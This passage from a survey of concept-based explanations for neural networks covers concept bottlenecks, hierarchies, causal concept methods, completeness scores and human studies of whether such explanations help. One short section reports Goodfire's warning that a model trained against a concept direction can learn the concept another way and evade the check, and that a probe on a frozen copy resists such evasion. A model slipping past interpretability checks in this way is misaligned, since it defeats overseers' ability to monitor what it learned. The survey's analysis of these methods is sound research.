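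The object-based system had most of its advantage before any corrections. Its first part had already learned to recognise objects and attributes from the original CLEVR scenes, where grey didn't identify a class. The corrections came from a program that supplied the right answer for every training image, whereas a person would make mistakes and get tired. The importance table shows which attributes mattered but not how the network combined them. Explanations improved least for classes whose rules involve counting. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the second network counts poorly.

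### Tests in which the true rule is known

Researchers can grade explanations on CLEVR-Hans because its designers wrote the rules. Müller and Holzinger designed *Kandinsky Patterns* for the same purpose. The figures are simple drawings of circles, squares and triangles in red, yellow or blue, and a pattern is the set of all figures that satisfy a rule, such as "all the shapes have the same colour". The tests can include near misses, which break the rule only slightly. A researcher trains a network on figures that do and don't fit the pattern, obtains an explanation in any of the forms described here, and compares it with the rule.

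The researcher knows the rule behind the labels, but the network may have learned a different one. If the explanation is "there are no blue shapes", either the explanation is wrong or the network learned that rule. Near misses help show which. If the network correctly rejects a figure with one yellow shape among the red ones, it isn't just checking for blue, so the explanation must be wrong. Shapes and colours are easy to detect in the drawings, so an explanation method that passes this test may still fail on photographs.

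### Building concepts from other concepts

The explanations so far use "octagon" as a basic term, but a hierarchy can place it under a more general concept such as "polygon". *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes *concept splitting*, a way to find the more specific concepts without labels for them. The method starts with a concept embedding model trained only on general concepts. If people have labelled signs only as "polygon" or "not polygon", the embeddings of octagons may still differ consistently from those of triangles.

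The method finds such differences with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each embedding using only a few features from a large learned set. Each feature becomes a new yes-or-no concept, which a person can name by looking at the training images that activate it most. For example, "contains vegetables" might split into "contains onions" and "contains carrots". Hill and colleagues then train a new model on both the broad and the narrower concepts.

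The new model estimates the general concept from the specific ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\big(p^{+} + 1 - p^{-}\big)$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the highest probability among sub-concepts that occur only when the general concept is present, and $p^{-}$ is the highest among those that occur only when it is absent. If "octagon" has a probability of 0.9 and "round" has 0.05, "polygon" gets 0.925. This calculation assumes that the sub-concepts cover every case. A pentagon that matches none of them might give $p^{+} = 0.1$, and "polygon" would then get only 0.525.

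*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, adds a third level by giving each feature its own smaller autoencoder, which contributes only when that feature is active. "Apple" can then split into "red apple" and other varieties. The table compares both versions with models that have no hierarchy. The concept scores are the probability that an image with a discovered concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

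| | Digit sums | Simple shapes | CUB birds | Animals | Kitchen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy: network without concepts | 94% | 89% | 80% | 98% | 63% |
| Task accuracy: ordinary bottleneck | 23% | 78% | 65% | 97% | 60% |
| Task accuracy: two levels | 92% | 87% | 74% | 98% | 57% |
| Task accuracy: three levels | 92% | 87% | 73% | 97% | 58% |
| Concept score: two levels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
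| Concept score: three levels | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The extra level barely reduced accuracy. But the average concept scores leave out the least interpretable features, because Hill and colleagues compared the discovered features with a list of concepts they expected to find and counted only matches that scored above 0.7. The excluded features might still appear in explanations. Correcting a discovered concept often improved the decision, but for some concepts it had no effect or made the decision worse.

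A hierarchy of this kind also loses some of the reuse that simple concepts allow, because "red apple" is a unit under "apple" and doesn't share a concept of red with a "red octagon" unit elsewhere.

### General concepts early, specific ones late

Most bottlenecks place all their concepts just before the decision. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, spread the concepts over several layers, with the general ones first.

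Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, arranges the concepts by pairing sets of classes with sets of attributes. In each pair, the attributes are exactly those that all the classes share, and the classes are all those that have every one of the attributes. Suppose there are three signs: stop (red, octagonal, lettered), no entry (red, round) and parking (blue, square, lettered). "Red" pairs with stop and no entry, and "letters" pairs with stop and parking. "Octagon" can't form a pair without other attributes, because the only octagonal sign is also red and lettered. The pairs form a *lattice*, a hierarchy in which pairs with more classes and fewer attributes are higher up. The lattice also shows that "octagon" can't be distinguished from "red octagon with letters" using these three signs alone.

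Vemuri and colleagues decide where each level belongs by sorting the representations at each stage of the network into as many clusters as there are classes, then counting the average number of classes in each cluster. They match this number to the average number of classes per pair at each level of the lattice. At the chosen stages, the network must predict the attributes of that level and the group of classes still possible. Each stage's class scores also affect the next stage's, so a class ruled out early tends to stay ruled out. For the stop sign, the explanation might begin with "red", which leaves stop and no entry, and end with "octagon".

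On 100 categories from ImageNet, this model was 91.9% accurate, compared with 88.3% for an ordinary bottleneck. On photographs of animals, it reached 92.1%, compared with 90.4% for the ordinary bottleneck and 93.1% for a concept embedding model. On CIFAR-100, it reached 79.5%, while a variant that placed all the levels of the lattice after the main network reached 82.4%. Placing general concepts in early layers therefore doesn't always improve accuracy.

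The staged design has a clearer benefit when people correct the network's mistakes. If the network confuses a dog with an elephant, it probably got a general attribute wrong, whereas confusing a dog with a cat suggests it got a specific one wrong. Vemuri and colleagues located the last stage at which the correct class was still possible and changed attributes there. In their tests on ImageNet categories, this fixed more mistakes than changing the same number of attributes at the final stage.

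Their test for leakage is harder to interpret. When they switched off 1% of the attributes at random, their model's accuracy on ImageNet categories fell from 91.9% to 60.6%, while the accuracy of a model whose hierarchy came from GPT-4 fell from 91.5% to 89.2%. They take the small fall as a sign that the GPT-4 version gets information from outside its concepts, but its remaining attributes could also have made up for the missing ones. On the animal photographs, their model lost only 0.6 points, which by the same reasoning would suggest leakage.

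### Hierarchies found inside trained networks

Hill and Vemuri designed their training to produce hierarchies, whereas researchers who study *circuits*, groups of connected units inside a network, look for hierarchies that ordinary training has produced. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a car detector in an image network called InceptionV1. Its incoming weights were positive for window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and for wheel detectors in the lower part. Windows at the bottom or wheels at the top reduced its activity. An explanation could therefore be "this is a car, because it has windows above wheels", even though nobody had labelled windows or wheels.

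This explanation comes from the weights the network uses, and it includes how the parts are arranged, which a list of concepts leaves out. But finding a circuit takes a lot of work, and a network may not contain one for the concept a person has in mind. A single unit can also respond to several concepts. In InceptionV1, the next layer spread the information about cars over many units that responded mainly to dogs, so the clear explanation covered only part of the path to the decision.

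### What would change if a concept were different?

A causal explanation can be tested by changing the value of a concept. In this sense, "It is a stop sign because it is red" means that the network would have given a different answer if its value for red had been lower. In the weighted sum, lowering red to 0 reduces the score from 1.4 to −2.4, so the answer depended on red.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a network so that the concepts it reports are the ones that affect its output. Their system, CCW-Net, adds two parts to a finished network. The first, an encoder, turns the network's last representation into one vector for each concept. The second computes the output from these vectors alone. A vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to the output. The vector's direction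 can record details of how the concept appears.

Let $h_0$ be the output when all the vectors are zero, $h$ the output with their actual values, and $\Delta_j$ the change from $h_0$ when only concept $j$ is switched on. Training encourages three conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Switching on a concept that is absent leaves the output unchanged |
| Sufficiency | $h_0$ plus the $\Delta_j$ of the concepts that are present equals the correct output |
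| Independence | $h - h_0 = \sum_j \Delta_j$ |

An optional fourth condition stops a few of the concepts that are present from taking all the credit.

Under the first condition, switching on "triangle", which is absent from the stop sign, should leave the answer "stop sign" unchanged, even though a triangular sign isn't a stop sign. This keeps absent concepts out of the explanation but discourages sensible answers to "what if it were a triangle?" Independence, like a weighted sum, assumes that each concept's effect doesn't depend on the others, so it doesn't suit a rule under which red matters only if the sign is an octagon.

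Rountree and colleagues tested the system on flying one aircraft behind another, driving a simulated racing car and identifying birds. In the flying task, the concepts were climbing, diving, and pointing the nose ahead of the other aircraft ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"). The team compared pairs of similar moments that differed in one concept, such as climbing instead of diving. They swapped the concept vectors between the two moments and measured how much each swap changed the controls. The table shows how much of the measured effect came from concepts that were present.

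| | Aircraft | Driving | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net with the causal conditions | 94.5% | 89.8% | not tested |
| CCW-Net without them | 88.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Earlier concept-based model | 50.0% | 33.1% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the network's design, since the version without the causal conditions already did much better than the earlier models. The earlier models also predicted concepts accurately, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the decision depends on the concepts present. For aircraft and driving, the earlier models' scores are what you would expect if every concept mattered equally. For birds, equal importance would give a score of only about 6%, because an average image had about seven of the 112 concepts, so the earlier model did better than its score suggests.

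When the comparison changed "climb" to "dive", the aircraft score considered only the vectors for the other concepts. If the "lead pursuit" vector also carried information about climbing, its effect would raise the score. A high score shows that absent concepts have little influence on the controls, but not that each concept has the effect its name suggests. In the driving test, CCW-Net imitated the original driver much less accurately than the earlier model, with an error of 0.042 compared with 0.0015, though both completed the task.

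In a placebo test, the team added a concept that should have had no bearing on how to fly the aircraft. Without the causal conditions, this placebo carried 98.2% of the effect. The network imitated the correct controls just as well and still predicted the real concepts accurately, so neither measure revealed the problem. Each concept had a vector of 16 numbers, which probably gave the network room to send the necessary information through the placebo.

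With the causal conditions, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%. This is a large improvement, but still above the 20% that an even split among the five concepts would give. In a larger version of the network, the placebo's share was 36.2% even with the conditions. An explanation from such a model could still omit much of what determined the output. The method is also sensitive to labelling errors. When 10% of the aircraft labels were wrong, the share of the effect from concepts that were present fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the concept predictions hardly changed.

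### How much of the decision do the concepts cover?

An explanation can be true and still leave out most of what the network used. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a *completeness* score:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts alone} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

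Suppose a network identifies stop signs with 95% accuracy, guessing gives 50%, and the concepts alone give 86%. The completeness is the concepts' gain over guessing divided by the network's gain, which is 0.36 / 0.45, or 0.8. To measure the accuracy of the concepts alone, the method trains a small network to rebuild the original network's activations from the concept values. It then passes them through the original network's remaining layers, so that the score still depends on the network being explained.

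Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and can't simply be divided among them. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that accepts an input when an odd number of concepts are present, with each concept present half the time. All the concepts together have a completeness of 1, but if any one is removed, the rest predict the network's decision no better than guessing and have a completeness of 0.

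They use the Shapley value from game theory to divide the credit among the concepts. It averages how much completeness a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could join the set. Suppose "octagon" alone has a completeness of 0.7, "red" alone 0.5 and both together 0.8. "Octagon" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.3 if second, so its share is 0.5. "Red" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.8, the completeness of both concepts together.

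Yeh and colleagues search for concepts that are complete and easy to recognise. They tested the search on images with up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, where only five kinds affected the labels. The five concepts it found matched the five relevant shapes with an alignment score of 0.98, compared with 0.74 for an earlier method that groups similar pieces of images. On animal photographs, it found that grass was an important concept for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A list of concepts written in advance might have contained only body parts and missed the background.

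In a network that judged film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two corresponded to negative phrases and two to more positive ones. Adding phrases typical of the most negative concept to the reviews lowered their average score from 0.52 to 0.10, so the concept had a strong effect. However, a phrase such as "wasting my time" does make a review more negative, so the drop doesn't show that the network relied on the right evidence in the original reviews.

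High completeness does not show that the concepts match their names. A large set of random directions could also score well, just as it can make a post-hoc bottleneck accurate. The formula measures accuracy against the correct labels, not the network's own answers, so the concepts could fail to reproduce some of the network's mistakes. Completeness is also an average over many images, so a set that scores 0.97 may still leave out the reason for a particular decision, such as a network's answer for a stop sign half covered in snow.

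## Do concept explanations help people?

Suppose a network classifies a sign as a stop sign and displays the reasons "red", "octagon" and "letters". Even if those are the true reasons, they may not help the person who reads them. Studies often treat four possible benefits as one: people may like the explanation, predict the network's output from it, notice when the output is wrong, or make better decisions with it. Each benefit needs separate evidence, because someone can like an explanation and still accept a wrong output.

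### Liking an explanation

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe two online experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items under one of four conditions:

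- without help
- with the answer of a concept bottleneck model
- with the answer and a display of which of six concepts the model had detected
- with the same display and the option to switch concepts on or off and see whether the answer changed

Afterwards, the 531 people who had received help rated the system on eight statements, including whether they liked using it for decisions. The three groups did not differ significantly on any statement. In both experiments, though, people who had switched at least one concept were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than the answer-only group was, perhaps because they had become more aware of its mistakes.

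People can also rate explanations highly when they have been given little explanation. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a model. Some saw only the recommended move, while others also saw concepts such as the total of their cards. With the more accurate of two models, people who saw concepts rated the quality of the explanations at 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.74 among people who saw none. Each group had only 13 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

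In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), nearly 100 people each received one of four versions of a symbolic explanation, some of which grouped or removed irrelevant details. People's ratings of usefulness did not differ between the versions, so such ratings are a poor way to choose between explanations.

### Predicting the model's output

Researchers call an explanation *simulatable* if people can use it to predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output would change if the input changed, for example whether the network would still output "stop sign" if the sign were blue.

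*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 125 people could predict the output of a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph. A computer used a weighted sum of these concepts to update the scores of four possible classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the network would predict. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

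| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised, out of those present | 72% | 61% | 57% | – |
| Correct predictions of the network's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17 s | 28 s | 46 s | 12 s |

For the concept groups, a prediction counted as correct if the concepts people ticked gave the network's class the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy with the best concept explanation was 4.8 percentage points higher than with examples, less than a fifth of the typical spread between participants. The concept explanation also took longer to use.

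Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation, applied to the true concept labels, gave the network's class, so anyone who ticked exactly the right concepts would have scored 100%. People scored about 35 points lower because their ticks did not match the labels. A correct explanation is of limited use to someone who can't reliably tell which concepts are present.

Some researchers replace the participants with language models, which makes larger tests affordable. *ConSim* (2025) does this for concept explanations but treats the results as an approximation, not a substitute for human studies. These models can bypass explanations, according to the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. For example, a language model that can do the task itself might predict the right output without using the concepts.

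### Noticing the model's mistakes

In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, the model was wrong about two of the ten items each person saw. On the emails it got wrong, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. This is the clearest evidence that concepts help people resist a wrong answer, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

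That result did not carry over to the birds. The published averages imply that people who saw fixed concepts were right about roughly half of the birds the model got wrong, while people working alone were right about roughly 70%. The differences on these birds were not statistically significant, but they give no sign that the concepts helped people avoid the model's mistakes.

People were better at noticing wrong concepts. In the bird experiment, those who could switch concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the correct ones. About a third of this group never changed anything, so the others changed about half of the wrong concepts they saw. For the emails, the whole group changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones.

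Furby and colleagues also tested 12 dermatology clinicians, who each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that got 70% of them right. The clinicians could move a slider to change a concept's value. In the 32 cases where they did, they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% in the other cases. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concept values brought the clinicians' trust closer to the model's accuracy.

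However, clinicians may have used the sliders because they already doubted the answer. Agreeing with the model 66% of the time also doesn't mean that the answers they rejected were wrong. Clinicians who changed concepts were 78.6% accurate and those who didn't were 78.0%, so there is no sign that the sliders helped clinicians find the model's errors.

### Making better decisions

The table shows the share of all items that people classified correctly in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues. The model alone would have scored 80% on both tasks.

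| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concept bottleneck models than with no help, but most of the gain came from seeing the model's answer. Showing them the concepts too raised accuracy by another two to four points, which was not significant in either task. For the emails, seeing fixed concepts as well as the answer multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.2.

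Bogani and colleagues report a larger benefit for people who used the concepts actively. After excluding the 30 of 86 people in the bird experiment who had never switched a concept, they found that the rest scored 86%, significantly more than the answer-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). But this exclusion undoes part of the random assignment, because people who switch concepts may also look at the birds more carefully. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion didn't make this difference for the emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because careful looking may matter more for unfamiliar birds.

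The Blackjack experiment gives some support for concepts without any switching. With the accurate model, people who saw concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the recommendation. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement, not harm. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual 0.05 threshold.

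Letting people change the concept values brought no significant further gain in Blackjack. Koh and colleagues had shown that a program could improve a model's decisions by entering true concept values, but about two thirds of the changes people made in the Blackjack games explored the model's behaviour or expressed uncertainty, rather than simply correcting the values. People often made the concept values more accurate, but the model's decisions improved only in the version with the less accurate model.

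Concepts may also help people learn a task they will later do alone. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Das and colleagues, in which people played a game unaided, then with concept explanations, then unaided again. The explanations improved their performance in two games, but each condition had only 15 people.

### How many concepts can people use?

The usual advice to show no more than 32 concepts comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues. They showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the network's output, and asked which they preferred. Of those asked, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. By comparison, the original concept bottleneck model for birds used 112 concepts, and models that take their concepts from a vision-language model can use thousands.

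The figure of 32 is a rough limit on how many concepts people prefer, because the choices jumped from 32 to 64. The limit on how many they can use was not measured. No participant tried to recognise more than 32 concepts in a photograph, although recognition had already become worse at 16. The participants were online workers with little knowledge of machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

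A search found no replication, but later studies have followed the advice. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts for this reason, and Furby and colleagues put their concepts in a scrollable list so that people saw only a few at first.

### Imprecise and wrong concepts

Some methods explain a decision with example images instead of words, and the examples never match the new image exactly. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied how people judge these mismatches. A simulated AI system classified 60 railway scenes as dangerous or not, and 33 people rated its performance from 0 to 100. For each scene, they saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the system had recognised. The left column describes the snippets for a scene with a person walking on the tracks, and the ratings are averages over all the scenes.

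| Snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking, on the tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothing | 31.9 |

Müller had expected the second row to score as highly as the first. A system that groups everyone on the tracks together, whatever they are doing, has picked out what makes the scene dangerous. But participants rated this generalisation lower than an exact match, and no higher than snippets that all showed the same wrong action. They reacted strongly, however, when the snippets showed the wrong position.

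This is a problem for explaining any general concept through examples. A good set of examples for "red" would contain red objects of many shapes, and people might see that variety as sloppiness. A written label such as "on the tracks" could show what the examples have in common, but Müller's snippets had no labels.

People's judgement of the system also depended on whether they agreed with its answer, so a system can get credit for an answer people agree with even when its reasons are poor. Participants gave the system 44 points when they agreed that a scene was dangerous, even if the snippets matched only in clothing, and 41 points when they disagreed, even if the snippets matched perfectly.

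Müller measured ratings of performance, not trust. Bogani and colleagues came closer to measuring trust by checking how often people rejected a correct answer about a bird. Each wrongly detected concept lowered the odds of accepting the correct answer by 28% among people who couldn't change the concepts, but didn't lower them among people who could. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from no effect, so this is only a hint that wrong concepts make people distrust right answers.

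Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, argue that designers should check how many of the displayed concepts are present in the image. Ordinary concept accuracy can hide mistakes. If an image contains 10 of 100 possible concepts, a model that detects none of them is still right about the other 90. Their score, also called Clarity, combines the share of active concepts that are correct, the share of concepts that stay inactive, and accuracy on the task. They report that it followed people's trust more closely than standard measures did.

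### Are simple concepts easier to use?

A search found no studies that compare basic concepts, such as colour and shape, with complex ones. The claim that simple concepts make better explanations for people therefore rests on indirect evidence.

The closest comparison is between the two experiments by Bogani and colleagues. The bird concepts were visible features such as a white throat or a striped chest, while the email concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone". Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds but only 74% for the emails. Active use of the concepts was associated with higher accuracy only for the birds. This may be because clear concepts are easier to use, but it could also be because the birds were less familiar to participants than emails, or because one task used pictures and the other text.

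Some evidence suggests that people without training can describe explanations in basic terms. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), members of the public described explanations using properties such as shape and texture. They usually mentioned overall shape to say that it had been preserved, and other properties to point out differences. But the instructions had included the terms "overall shape", "texture" and "grey tone", and many answers were vague, such as "design differs".

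Müller's results show that people can overlook even an obvious colour. Some of the irrelevant snippets had only a simple feature in common, such as red clothing or blue jeans. When participants described what the system had seen in the irrelevant snippets, only 42% of their descriptions mentioned such a feature. The low ratings for these snippets also show that an easily seen concept can still be a bad reason for a decision.

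A concept that is simple for a person may be hard for a network to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well networks recognised concepts with how well they recognised the classes those concepts were supposed to explain, using a precision score adjusted for how common each concept or class was. The median score was 7.6% for concepts in everyday scenes and 37.5% for the scenes themselves. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The network recognised "bathroom" (43%) better than "toilet" (40%) or "shower" (19%), which casts doubt on the explanation that it identifies a bathroom by first finding the toilet.

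The comparison favoured the classes, because the scene network had trained on them directly, while the concepts relied on only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. The medians also cover many kinds of concept, so they don't show how colours or simple shapes would do separately.

A direct test of whether simple concepts help people more would show two groups the same photographs and model answers, with the same number of equally accurate concepts. One group might see "red" and "octagon", and the other "official-looking" and "urgent". Both sets would need to be equally informative about the answer, because otherwise a difference between the groups could come from relevance instead of simplicity.

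## Can human concepts explain what large models do?

According to the *vocabulary objection*, a human concept basis either makes a model worse or fails to explain what it does, because a capable model may succeed by using distinctions that nobody has named. Suppose a network recognises forged road signs by a faint pattern in the paint that people have never noticed. If its designers let it use only the concepts "red", "octagon" and "letters", it will miss the forgeries. If they also let it use the pattern, it will catch them, but an explanation in the three named concepts will leave out the pattern.

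### Can training make a model use human concepts?

Critics of training for interpretability argue that deep learning works because a network is free to form its own categories, and that this freedom also makes the network hard to interpret. A designer can reward the network for using human concepts, but a weak reward leaves it almost as opaque as before, and a strong one removes the flexibility that made it capable. In a jointly trained concept bottleneck, the designer sets the strength of this reward through $\lambda$, the weight of the concept labels.

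The argument allows an exception when a human concept matches real structure in the data. Rewarding the network for using such a concept need not harm its performance and could even help it learn. Colour may be an example, since image generators learn light–dark and opponent-colour directions without labels. Nobody knows how many of the distinctions a large model needs match human concepts in this way.

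Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, published a related warning in February 2026. According to Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, many ways of using interpretability tools during training fail because they push against what the data teach the model. One of these is a simple form of gradient surgery, meant to stop a model from learning a particular concept. The gradient $g$ shows in which direction training would move the network's activations, and the designer deletes the part of it that lies along a concept direction $v$ of length 1:

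$$g' = g - (g \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the part of $g = (3, 1)$ that lies along $v = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 1)$. In Goodfire's example, the training text does basic mathematics in the voice of a pirate, and the designer wants the model to learn only the mathematics. Deleting the pirate direction doesn't work for long, because training on the text still favours pirate speech and the model learns to produce it another way. Anyone who checked only the original direction would then conclude that the model had not learned to talk like a pirate.

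Goodfire offers this as an illustration, not a measured result, and says that other algorithms let a model learn the mathematics without the pirate speech. In its own work on false statements, the reward came from a probe that read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not evade the probe by changing its activations. Goodfire reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model.

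The warning applies less when a designer labels red objects, because the labels are then part of what the model learns from the data. It applies more when the concept list is incomplete, and Goodfire's account would predict the leakage found in bottlenecks with incomplete lists.

### Naming only part of what the model uses

A designer can avoid much of this drawback by fixing only the concepts that matter for a particular purpose. A hospital checking whether a model's diagnoses depend on a patient's sex needs only that concept. Concept anchoring does this on a tiny scale by fixing the position of red and leaving other colours free. But the resulting explanation covers only the chosen concept, and the model may also represent that concept elsewhere.

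Another reply is to accept that some of the model's reasons have no names and measure how much they contribute. The model gets a residual side channel for these reasons, and every explanation includes the share of the output that came through it. Completeness scores serve a similar purpose for networks that are already trained. Reporting the unnamed share is more honest than listing only the named concepts, although a small unnamed share can still decide a close case.

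### Teaching people the model's concepts

Been Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, argues for enlarging the human vocabulary instead. The talk represents machine and human concepts as two overlapping sets, $M$ and $H$. Most explanation methods assume that everything important lies in $H$. Kim places move 37, a famous move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, in the part of $M$ outside $H$. Unexpected harmful behaviour is likely to come from there too, so Kim thinks people need to learn some of the machine concepts they lack.

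Kim and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It combines a network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The team looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \ge v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

at every step $t$, where $z$ is the network's representation of a position. A concept of this kind is more strongly present in the line of play that AlphaZero chose than in the lines it rejected.

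The team then filtered the candidates, which Kim says removed 96% of them. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained another AI system to imitate AlphaZero's moves in positions that showed the concept strongly, then tested that system on new positions. To check that the concept was new to people, they tried to rebuild its vector from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and looked for concepts whose vectors could be rebuilt better from AlphaZero's patterns.

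Finally, chess grandmasters chose moves in a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and chose moves in new positions. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a normal way to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 and later gave up its queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. This gave it a lasting advantage in position but no immediate checkmate. Kim reports that the players improved, some significantly, but that there were certain concepts none of them learned. Kim describes comparing each player's results before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

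The study suggests that people can learn at least some concepts from outside their vocabulary. Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because it has clear winners and a rating system that identifies the best players, whereas doctors may disagree about who the experts are. The grandmasters also received moves without a verbal explanation and had to work out the idea themselves. They could afterwards describe the queen sacrifice as a way to provoke weaknesses in Black's position, but learning to use a concept is different from having a word that would explain it to a patient or a judge.

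### Concept layers added to language models

Language models test the objection more broadly, because they deal with far more subjects than a bird classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added concept layers to existing models for two kinds of task. The first was classifying texts such as film reviews and news articles. They used ChatGPT to generate between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, and a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to score how closely each text matched each concept.

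These models came within 0.6 percentage points of a standard RoBERTa model's accuracy on all four datasets, and did slightly better on two. Without a correction to the concept scores, their accuracy was about 3.5 points lower on average. The correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a class other than the text's own. If "overpriced" belongs to negative restaurant reviews, a positive review that complains about the prices gets a zero for "overpriced". The corrected scores therefore contain information about the correct class, much as species-level labels do for birds, so high accuracy doesn't show that the units detect only the concepts they are named after.

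The model's decisions depended on the units. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the model's classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews described something as overpriced. For the other 21%, either the unit had responded to something else or the checking model had missed the complaint.

The second task was to write text, which requires more than a short list of concepts. Sun and colleagues used Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and used only the datasets' own categories, such as "sport" and "business", as concepts. An unlabelled layer beside the concept layer carried all other information. To keep the named concepts out of the unlabelled layer, they trained a linear classifier to detect them there, and trained the layer to make the classifier's answers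 uninformative.

With this precaution, raising the unit for a category produced text of that category in 76–95% of cases, compared with 21–69% without it. The unlabelled layer may still hold concept information that a linear classifier can't detect. On three of the four datasets, the text was also less fluent than a standard model's, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. For restaurant and business reviews, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 13.0. Sun and colleagues consider such differences small because clearly broken text can reach about 500.

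### Steerling-8B

In a more ambitious attempt, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a concept layer from the beginning (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers built one from 6.6 million documents, cut into 44 million short passages. A language model gave the passages about 500 million descriptive tags, 14 million of them distinct. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, removed incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates, and a language model named the rest. This left about 33,600 subject-matter concepts, to which the researchers added about 130 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to AI safety. A smaller network then learned to apply all 33,732 labels to the training text.

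The concept layer sits just before the model's output. The score $\ell_y$ of each possible next word $y$ is a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that belongs to no concept. The explanation of the last step is therefore exact, as it is in a bottleneck with a linear final layer.

Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to each word comes from the concept layer. That figure includes about 100,000 concepts that the model developed without labels, so it doesn't show whether the named concepts supply most of the output or only a little. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* presents the layer as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports.

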